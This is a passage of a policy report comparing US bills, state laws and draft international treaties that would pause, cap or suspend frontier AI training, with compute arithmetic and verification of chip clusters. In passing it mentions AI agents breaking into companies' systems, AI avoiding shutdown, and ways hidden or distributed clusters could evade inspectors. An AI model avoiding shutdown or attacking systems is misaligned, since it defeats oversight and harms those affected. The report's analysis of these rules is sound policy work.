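At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal rules on suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is a much lower standard than proof that the risk is more likely than not to exist. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would judge its own evidence.

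A company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed, unless it claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. In the example, the first ordinary lawsuit would come on 10 April, after 40 days of suspension. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear it. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The judge would assess whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable and could not overturn it merely for disagreeing with it. The suspension would continue during the case unless the court ordered otherwise.

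This gives officials more freedom than the California recommendations, which require "compelling" evidence, and far more than Anthropic's draft bill, under which a judge would first have to approve a suspension.

A company that violated an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### What an order could and could not stop

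The power over "development" is the bill's clearest difference from the EU's Article 93, which refers to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A company might still argue that the Secretary could not halt a first training run. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model that has used 6 × 10^25 so far would not yet qualify. The government would answer that the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training", and that a power over development would mean little if it began only when training ended. The government's reading seems better, although adding a sentence to the definition would remove the doubt.

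Evidence would be a bigger obstacle, because the Secretary would need grounds to believe that an unfinished model, or the process of training it, already presented a catastrophic risk. The planned size of a training run would not be enough on its own, even at 10^28 operations.

An order would also name particular models and cover modified versions of them and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on their outputs. That would prevent a company from copying the suspended model's abilities into a new one. But the company could move the same 100,000 chips to an unrelated run the next day, even a larger one, and continue it until the Secretary made a separate determination about that model.

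The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one that restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June would be unenforceable if it was based on catastrophic risk and the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The protection wouldn't cover models below that threshold, so officials could still try to restrict them under older laws.

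### Pre-emption and the November rewrite

In June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a much broader discussion draft. It was nearly 270 pages long, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models, but states could still have passed general laws and regulated models after deployment. One of its co-sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued that fifty different state laws would hold back American companies and help China.

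The July House text kept the idea but made it more specific. States could not "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that the duties it already imposes are not "new", but the word "enforce" suggests that the sponsor meant to displace existing laws.

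That list includes neither a state power to shut down a model nor a limit on the compute used for AI research, so both of the California administration's November recommendations might survive even the strict version of the bill. A company would probably argue that a state shutdown order interferes with the federal procedure, but section 8 makes that procedure exclusive only for federal officials.

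Lau and colleagues reported that in November Obernolte was rewriting the bill to pre-empt only less strict state laws. The federal rules would then be a minimum, and states could keep or add stronger duties. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would presumably replace California's usual 15 days. The change weakens one of the industry's main reasons for supporting a federal law, since companies might still have to follow several sets of rules.

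### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.R. 10538 the next day. The legislation would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It is separate from Sanders's earlier bill on data centres, S. 4214.

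The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust every year. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* gives the same figure. The sponsors' own summaries contain no number, so the figure rests on press accounts.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not release systems they had not already released. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

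That condition gives a great deal of influence to people who may dislike the law. If the president didn't nominate a secretary or the Senate didn't confirm one, the pause could last for years, making 10^25 a lasting cap. A president who wanted training to resume would have an incentive to staff the department quickly and issue lenient rules.

### Which models the pause would reach

The threshold is low by 2026 standards, so a company could fall under the pause without being at the frontier. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would pass 10^25 operations in just under three days, and at $3 per chip-hour the run would cost about $21 million.

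On the estimates given earlier, the pause would cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Grok 4, and probably many newer models. McCandlish's support for a 10^25 threshold in other rules suggests that at least some of Anthropic's models fall between 10^25 and 10^26. The pause would cover models in that range, but the FRONTIER Act would not.

The pause covers changes to already released models and the release of new ones, so people could apparently keep using existing models, including those in ChatGPT. OpenAI almost certainly could not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved in the autumn.

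The ban on fine-tuning would also cover small changes to models that anyone can download. A hospital that spent three hours adapting Llama 3.1 to summarise medical notes would be modifying a covered system, even if it used less than a millionth of the original training compute. Unless the final text makes an exception, the ban might also prevent developers from training a dangerous flaw out of a released model. The EU's one-third rule avoids the hospital's problem, and a sensible version of the pause would need a similar rule and an exception for safety repairs.

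### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The permanent ban has no compute threshold, so its reach depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The sponsors changed that definition between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The earlier version is in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the later one is in the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

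| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with humans | Matches or exceeds it | Exceeds it |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Danger that also qualifies a system | Ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

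The first definition might have covered models that companies already sell, because current systems match people at coding, translation, mathematics and many office tasks, which a prosecutor could reasonably call a broad range. The definition also included systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The later wording, "exceeds" and "most domains", sets a considerably higher bar. Dropping "undermining" from the summary also matters, because a system that spreads political falsehoods might undermine a government with no prospect of overthrowing it.

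Neither version specifies which humans a system should be compared with. A system could outperform the average adult in most fields long before it outperformed the best specialist in each, and a developer facing prison would need to know which standard applies.

### Precursor capabilities

The bill would also prohibit systems with what HK01 describes as precursor traits of superintelligence. These include avoiding shutdown commands on their own, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping people design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Casar told reporters that recursive self-improvement was a critical target of the bill, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

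This part could restrict models much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in 2026, which looks very much like an unauthorised cyberattack. If the prohibition applies to any model that has shown the trait once, some existing models may already be illegal under the bill. If it applies only to models that still have the trait after the developer adds safeguards, much more would depend on the department's tests.

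The sponsors want the department to supervise the removal of such capabilities. Removing one usually requires more training, which the pause would forbid for any system above 10^25 FLOP. The bill would therefore need to let developers do this training under supervision before the department was fully staffed.

### Approval after the pause, and penalties

When the pause ended, a system of prior approval would replace it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and separate approval to deploy them. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions only approval before deployment. If Tom's Guide is right about development, the bill would create the first American licensing requirement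 for training. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could receive up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, courts or officials could strip an offending company of its right to operate, dissolve it and seize the assets involved.

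### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The vagueness of "superintelligence" is the bill's most serious legal weakness. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear enough what it forbids, and there is no agreed test for whether a system exceeds humans in most domains. Under the bill, a scientific advisory board would help the department decide, which is reasonable for a regulator but leaves developers uncertain until the department acts. The pause is easier to defend on this point because a company can calculate whether a run will reach 10^25 operations.

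Opponents also fear that other countries would move ahead. The sponsors answer that the bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But an American pause would start immediately, and an agreement with China could take years. Existing chip controls wouldn't prevent large Chinese training runs in the meantime, because a foreign data centre can rent Chinese companies enough chips without a licence to reach 10^25 operations in about 13 months. Foreign developers would still need far more chips to build a frontier model quickly, so the American lead would shrink gradually.

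Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF (2026), raised a third objection, calling a ban a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Sanders, accused of alarmism, said he would rather be called an alarmist than be a grandfather asleep at the wheel, but this does not answer Castro. The better reply is that people could keep using the models already on the market, so the pause would delay future benefits without withdrawing current ones. How much society would lose from the delay depends on how long it lasted, which the bill leaves open.

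The sponsors' most effective argument relies on the companies' own past promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic saying they would stop or pause development if they could not make it safe. Under a legal pause, companies could no longer use the excuse that a competitor might continue. But the pause would also apply to every developer above the 10^25 threshold, including those whose models have shown no dangerous behaviour, which goes beyond what the companies promised.

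Some of their employees support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

### Testing, incident plans and court orders

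Other proposals would interfere less with training. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes standardised and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause dangerous incidents. The programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

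The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to its official text. The energy secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill would let Congress lower the threshold as well as raise it, and would not let officials change it alone. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to CongressDocket. The bill would produce information about large models but would not cap their size.

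In July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill that appears to be the AI Kill Switch Act. Companies would have to report incidents to the government and prepare formal responses, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), whose headline describes a government right to switch AI off. Lieu argued that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic's models because it had nothing more suitable. Requiring a shutdown plan would make a halt quicker to carry out, whoever ordered it, much as SB 1047 would have done in California.

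Anthropic's draft bill would use the same kind of outside assessors as the FRONTIER Act and set the same 72-hour deadline for reporting an immediate danger. Mehr News, relaying Reuters and Politico, reports that developers could pay the assessors as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

The draft would require a judge's approval, which would protect a company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, a real concern after the confused events of June. Getting approval would also delay the order when a model might already be attacking computer systems. The delay could be short, because a court can act within hours on an urgent request, but the judge would have to rely heavily on the government's technical account. It is unclear whether the court's order could extend to training. News reports describe it as covering only release and use. If they are right, the draft would give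 the government less power over a dangerous training run than the FRONTIER Act would.

Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, plans a further bill. He does not seem to have introduced its text, so it is unclear whether the bill would restrict training.

### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers on 3 November. The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor of the House superintelligence bill, urged her party to put a pause on advanced AI at the top of its agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Congress does not appear to have voted on any of these bills by early December.

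| Proposal | Effect on training | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend development of a particular model | Obernolte is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | A pause at 10^25 operations, then prior approval; a permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Government testing, with no limit on size | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; no later action known |
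| AI Kill Switch Act | Company plans for slowing or shutting down systems | Proposed in July; no vote known |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No suspension without a judge; power over training unclear | Circulated in Congress; not known to have a sponsor |
| Khanna's bill | Not yet known | Planned |

S. 4214 and the other bills already introduced will lapse in early January unless they pass first. The new majority could give the superintelligence bill a hearing, which Republican leaders would not. But many Democrats haven't endorsed a pause, and President Trump could veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

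The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because a Republican wrote it and it would work through an existing department. The hardest issue is pre-emption, because the White House wants a federal law that displaces state rules and Obernolte's rewrite would leave the strictest ones in place. That may win Democratic votes, but it gives Trump less reason to sign a bill that would also let the government halt the training of an American company's model.

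## Proposed international caps on training compute

A pause in the United States alone would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed worldwide caps on training compute. The lowest cap is 10^24 operations, which the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would pass in about seven hours. The highest is 10^27, a thousand times as much.

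### Four proposals and their figures

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four give figures for the compute threshold, and the other four deal with verification and leave it open.

The most detailed of these is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work mainly through hardware controls. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony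 Aguirre that he has since revised.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Monitoring or licensing from | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensing from 10^17 |
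| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licensing from 10^18 |

The 10^25 entry is less firm than it looks, because in their discussion of thresholds Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an "initial ceiling" cited in other proposals, and say that crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap helped write both papers, so the comparison may well reflect what he and his co-authors intended, but a treaty would need clearer wording.

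### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would promise not to carry out a training run above 10^24 operations and not to permit one within its jurisdiction. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to estimate the compute, give officials supervised access to its code and data, and get written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A new international agency could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

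The cap would still allow small language models. By the six-operations formula, training a model with 10 billion parameters on the 15.6 trillion tokens used for Llama 3.1 would take 9.4 × 10^23 operations, just below the cap. The agency could also authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

People could keep using existing models of any size, because many are free to download and no government could recall every copy. Further training of those models could use at most 10^23 operations. A much stricter 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have countries prohibit the civilian or military "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above its main threshold. If negotiators set that threshold at 10^24 operations, OpenAI would have to switch off GPT-4, and a hospital that had downloaded the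 largest version of Llama 3.1 would have to delete it.

Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties as precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the signatories already had, so they had to scrap dozens of large warships. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would likewise be lower than the training compute of current frontier models, though it would not require anyone to destroy a model.

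### Why the caps differ by a factor of a thousand

None of these proposals is based on a known figure for the compute needed to train a superintelligence. They differ in how they account for that uncertainty and in how much a cap is meant to achieve by itself.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI does not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in this way, but it set the cap below them as a safety margin, partly because a treaty might take a year or two to come into force and developers would by then need less compute for the same capability. A training run at the cap of 10^24 operations cost about a million dollars at the time. MIRI says it aims to prevent superintelligence, not to stop all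 progress, but the cap would largely do both, since few developers could improve on existing models within it.

Aguirre wants a hard cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and would manage powerful systems below it through licensing, safety standards and strict legal liability. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent disruptive human-level AI unless it is quite low, so a cap of 10^27 FLOP makes sense only alongside those other measures. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about half that amount, so developers could have kept training models of its size under licence.

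*Taking control* (2023), which Miotti helped write, recommended an initial cap of 10^24 because the vast majority of AI development needs far less. His 2025 proposal forbids training only above 10^27, but this higher cap is easier to accept because the proposal also requires licensing from 10^25 and limits speed.

The lower figure may also last longer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a developer could get from 10^24 operations what takes 10^27 today. Even the lowest cap would have to keep falling if training methods kept improving this way, so their draft also restricts research into more efficient methods and lets officials approve only runs that use methods on an agreed list.

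Two treaties with the same cap could differ in strictness if they count computation differently. Aguirre's definition, on the website of the essay Keep the Future Human, includes the computation used to produce a model's training data, traced back through any AI models that generated it. If a developer uses 7 × 10^26 operations to train a model on text written by an older model, and the older model took 4 × 10^26, the total under his definition would apparently be at least 1.1 × 10^27, which is over his cap.

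### How a speed limit supports a cap

A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^27 operations. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it would take 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years. These times are for chips running at full speed throughout. At 40% of full speed, they would be about nine and a half months and eight years.

Limiting every cluster to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100 chips at peak speed, would therefore make a violation of the 10^27 FLOP cap slow enough for inspectors to notice and stop. A speed limit is also easier to check than a limit on total compute, because inspectors can calculate a cluster's maximum speed from the number and type of its chips without learning what the chips are computing. The total depends on everything the chips have done for months.

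A limit on computing speed can't replace a cap on total training compute, since a developer could run a slow cluster for years or combine the results of several. *Keep the Future Human* describes Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s as a limit on how fast a finished AI system may run, so it would not constrain the cluster that trains the system.

Scher and colleagues would let people own up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring because, on their assumptions, a cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

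### Registers, inspections and controls on chips

Under the MIRI draft, countries would have 120 days to move every larger cluster into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the declared facilities, and countries could request short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

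New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could track each chip to its data centre, and governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection.

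Controls built into chips could make some inspections unnecessary. Aguirre describes chips that perform only a licensed number of operations and then stop until they receive new permission. Others would connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message. If the answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

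Aguirre believes that existing chips already have the hardware for a first version of such controls. Scher and colleagues are more cautious and cite an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Both may be right, because a control that stops a company from cheating might not stop an intelligence agency. A treaty between the United States and China has to guard against cheating by intelligence agencies, so it would depend on inspectors at first.

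### Hidden clusters and distributed training

Registers and inspections work only for chips that officials know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every facility above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment on the outside.

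The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to pass each cap, if each chip sustains the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed in earlier examples. (Scher and colleagues assume a speed about two and a half times higher.)

| Hidden chips | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^27 | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9½ months | 8 years | About 800 years | Looks like an ordinary building or container |
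| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | About 80 years | Cooling resembles that of a hotel or hospital |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Mostly visible to satellites unless someone conceals it |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months | Difficult to conceal |

The 10^24 cap has the largest safety margin but is the hardest to verify. A group with 1,000 hidden chips could break it in a month, while no cluster small enough to avoid detection by satellite could reach 10^27 in a useful time. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters just above its 16-chip limit. It accepts this weakness because it worries more about a cap that is too high than about one that is hard to enforce.

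There are also plenty of chips to hide. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for. Investigators might find some of these through informants, sales records and interviews, although a smaller site has fewer employees who could reveal it.

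A developer could also spread one training run across many small sites. Seventy sites with 15 chips each, or 1,050 chips, could pass 10^24 operations in about four weeks if they worked together efficiently over the internet. The MIRI draft would make this illegal because it treats chips as one cluster if their owner connects them to share work, but inspectors would have to find the sites and prove the connection. The draft also restricts research on distributed training to keep the method from improving.

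### States that do not join, or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the cap elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. Under their draft agreement, members would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside it, then impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would authorise cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. This is its most dangerous provision, because a government could act on mistaken intelligence about a data centre. The two founding members would review whether an attack was necessary, but a government might attack without waiting for the review.

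Belfield proposes a milder incentive, in which an international agency would certify each country's AI rules and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Those rules might eventually require prior approval for large training runs, but his description of them does not include a fixed cap.

A member could also break its promise openly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a 12-month withdrawal period in which the other members could ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. But a government that expelled the inspectors overnight would still have its data centres, and one cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 cap the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence gives others less time to react, but they accept this so that people can keep using current models.

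### The US–China dialogue

Governments have so far agreed to much less than the proposed caps. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

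Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the US-China talks on AI could cover AI agents that no one can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the round of talks planned for November took place.

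None of these subjects is a limit on training. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, pointed out that even the incident channel needs domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and an agreement on which incidents to pass on. The United States has such reporting duties only at state level.

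The dialogue resembles an early part of the path MIRI proposes, in which the two countries would set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other advance notice of major training runs before negotiating limits. Neither government's published account of the dialogue includes such notice.

All the treaty proposals with compute figures described here come from researchers and campaigners. As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have proposed treaty text with such a figure. Governments often keep negotiating drafts secret, so this is less certain than the absence of a cap from a published statute.

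## The same training runs under each rule

Two invented training runs make the rules easier to compare. Run A exceeds every compute threshold now in force. Run B exceeds the American and South Korean thresholds only in its final stage, reinforcement learning. Both use the cluster of 100,000 chips from earlier examples, which performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

### Run A: 3 × 10^26 operations

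Run A trains a dense model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

The cluster takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $625 million. The developer has earned $6 billion over the past three years, half of it in the last calendar year, and has spent $12 billion on AI. Its engineers work in California, New York and Illinois. It plans to offer the model as a public chatbot in every jurisdiction in the table, including mainland China.

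Training starts on 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The run passes 10^25 operations on 3 January and 10^26 on 29 January, and ends on 28 March. The table applies the rules as they stood in early December 2026, but as if Congress had passed the two bills and all their deadlines for companies had arrived.

| Instrument | Status | Trigger | Owed before training | Owed during training | Owed before release | Who could stop the run, and on what finding | Maximum penalty |
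|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission | Risk assessment and reduction; security; records | Model evaluation; summary of training content | No clear power over training. The Commission can have the model taken off the market where "necessary and appropriate" | 3% of turnover, here $90 million |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework | Compliance with the framework; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risks | Report on the model | Nobody under this law | $1 million per violation |
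| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | Disclosure statement; published framework | As in California, with 72 hours to report incidents | As in California | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | Disclosure statement | Incident reports within 72 hours | As in California | Nobody under this law | $1 million, then $3 million |
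| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force; no sanctions before 22 January 2027 at the earliest | At least 10^26 operations, the most advanced technology, and a broad and serious effect on people | Nothing | Risk assessment and reduction, though perhaps only once the system is finished | No approval; results go to the minister after the system qualifies | The science minister can order a company to end a violation, but probably not to end training | 30 million won (about $20,300) for ignoring an order |
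| China's rules on generative AI and research ethics | In force | A public service that can influence opinion; for ethics review, a sensitive project. No compute figure | Ethics review for some projects | Lawful data and underlying models | Security assessment and algorithm filing | An ethics committee could refuse a project it reviews. No published power depends on size | Mostly set by other laws; officials can suspend the service |
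| US federal orders | Reporting order revoked; Executive Order 14409 is voluntary | Classified test of cyber ability; no compute figure | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; the developer may offer early access | Nobody under these orders | None |
| FRONTIER Act | **Proposal** | More than 10^26 operations; this developer is in the top tier | Disclosure statement; published framework; outside assessor | Continuing assessment; yearly audit; incident reports | Report on the model | The Secretary of Commerce, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day and ten years in prison for defying an order |
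| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | **Proposal** | At least 10^25 operations | During the pause, no such training; afterwards, government authorisation | After the pause, compliance with the new department's safety rules | Approval | The pause itself stops the run, with no finding about the model | 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate |

Under the American, European and South Korean rules in force, the developer could start on 1 January without waiting for officials to respond. The Chinese rules would matter mainly when the model was released, because a Chinese ethics committee would not normally review work by engineers in California.

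The FRONTIER Act would let the run begin once the developer had completed the required paperwork. Read literally, the threshold that The Standard reports for the superintelligence bill would require the developer to stop training on 3 January, with about 3% of Run A complete.

### A dangerous test result during Run A

Suppose tests on 1 March show that the unfinished model can give expert help with a biological weapon. The run has used about 2 × 10^26 operations and has 27 days left.

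In the EU, the developer would have to reduce the risk. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would also have to decide by its own criteria whether it could continue. In California and New York, each state's attorney general could sue if the developer had promised in its framework to halt at this point, but a court would be unlikely to decide the case before 28 March. Illinois would have no framework to enforce until 2028.

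The FRONTIER Act would work much faster. If the outside assessor judged the catastrophic risk imminent on 1 March, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 March. A provisional order issued that day could stop the run at 2.1 × 10^26 operations. The model would have passed 10^26 five weeks earlier, so the developer could not argue that it was too small to be a frontier model.

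That speed would not be available in the law's first year. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives developers at least a year after enactment to publish a framework. They also have at least a year to hire an assessor, starting when the department licenses a suitable one. The emergency power has no such delay. If Congress had enacted the bill on 1 January, the Secretary could have halted Run A in March, but would have had to learn of the danger from the company, an employee or the government's own tests.

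### Fines compared with the cost of the run

The chips for Run A cost $7.2 million a day, or $300,000 an hour. At that rate, the maximum South Korean fine would pay for about four minutes of training, and a single $1 million fine in California for a little over three hours. The maximum EU fine would pay for 12.5 days.

The FRONTIER Act's fine for defying an emergency order, $10 million a day, is the only one higher than the daily cost of the chips. The bill's fine for training without a disclosure statement is ten times New York's but would total only about $870,000 over the whole run. A developer might pay such a fine to finish a valuable model, so the prison terms in the two bills would probably deter executives more than most of the fines.

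### Run B: a model that grows into the American threshold

Run B uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. We assume that the same developer carries out both stages without a break and that the cluster runs at the same speed throughout.

| Operations so far | Time | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | The European Commission expects to have been notified, because the estimate is above 10^25. California already treats the company as a frontier developer if it intends to do the reinforcement learning. |
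| 10^23 | 42 minutes | The model reaches the EU's indicative size for a general-purpose model. |
| 10^25 | Day 3 | The EU presumption applies. The proposed pause would forbid further training. |
| 8 × 10^25 | Day 24 | Pretraining ends. The model is still below the American and South Korean thresholds. |
| 10^26 | Day 29 | The model becomes a frontier model in the three states and under the FRONTIER Act, and meets the first South Korean condition. |
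| 1.1 × 10^26 | Day 32 | Reinforcement learning ends. |

Under California law, the company became a frontier developer on the first day if it had already planned the reinforcement learning, or around day 24 if it decided on the extra training only after seeing the pretrained model. The attorney general would need internal documents to know which happened.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could also count as a frontier developer from the first day. A commentary on the bill, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, instead dates the basic duties from the day the run crosses the threshold. For incident reports, the later date fits the text better, because the bill defines an incident by what happens to a frontier model. If thieves copied the model's parameters on day 25, the company would not yet have to report the theft. If they copied them on day 30, the company would have to report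 the theft within 72 hours of learning of it.

### Which version of Run B counts

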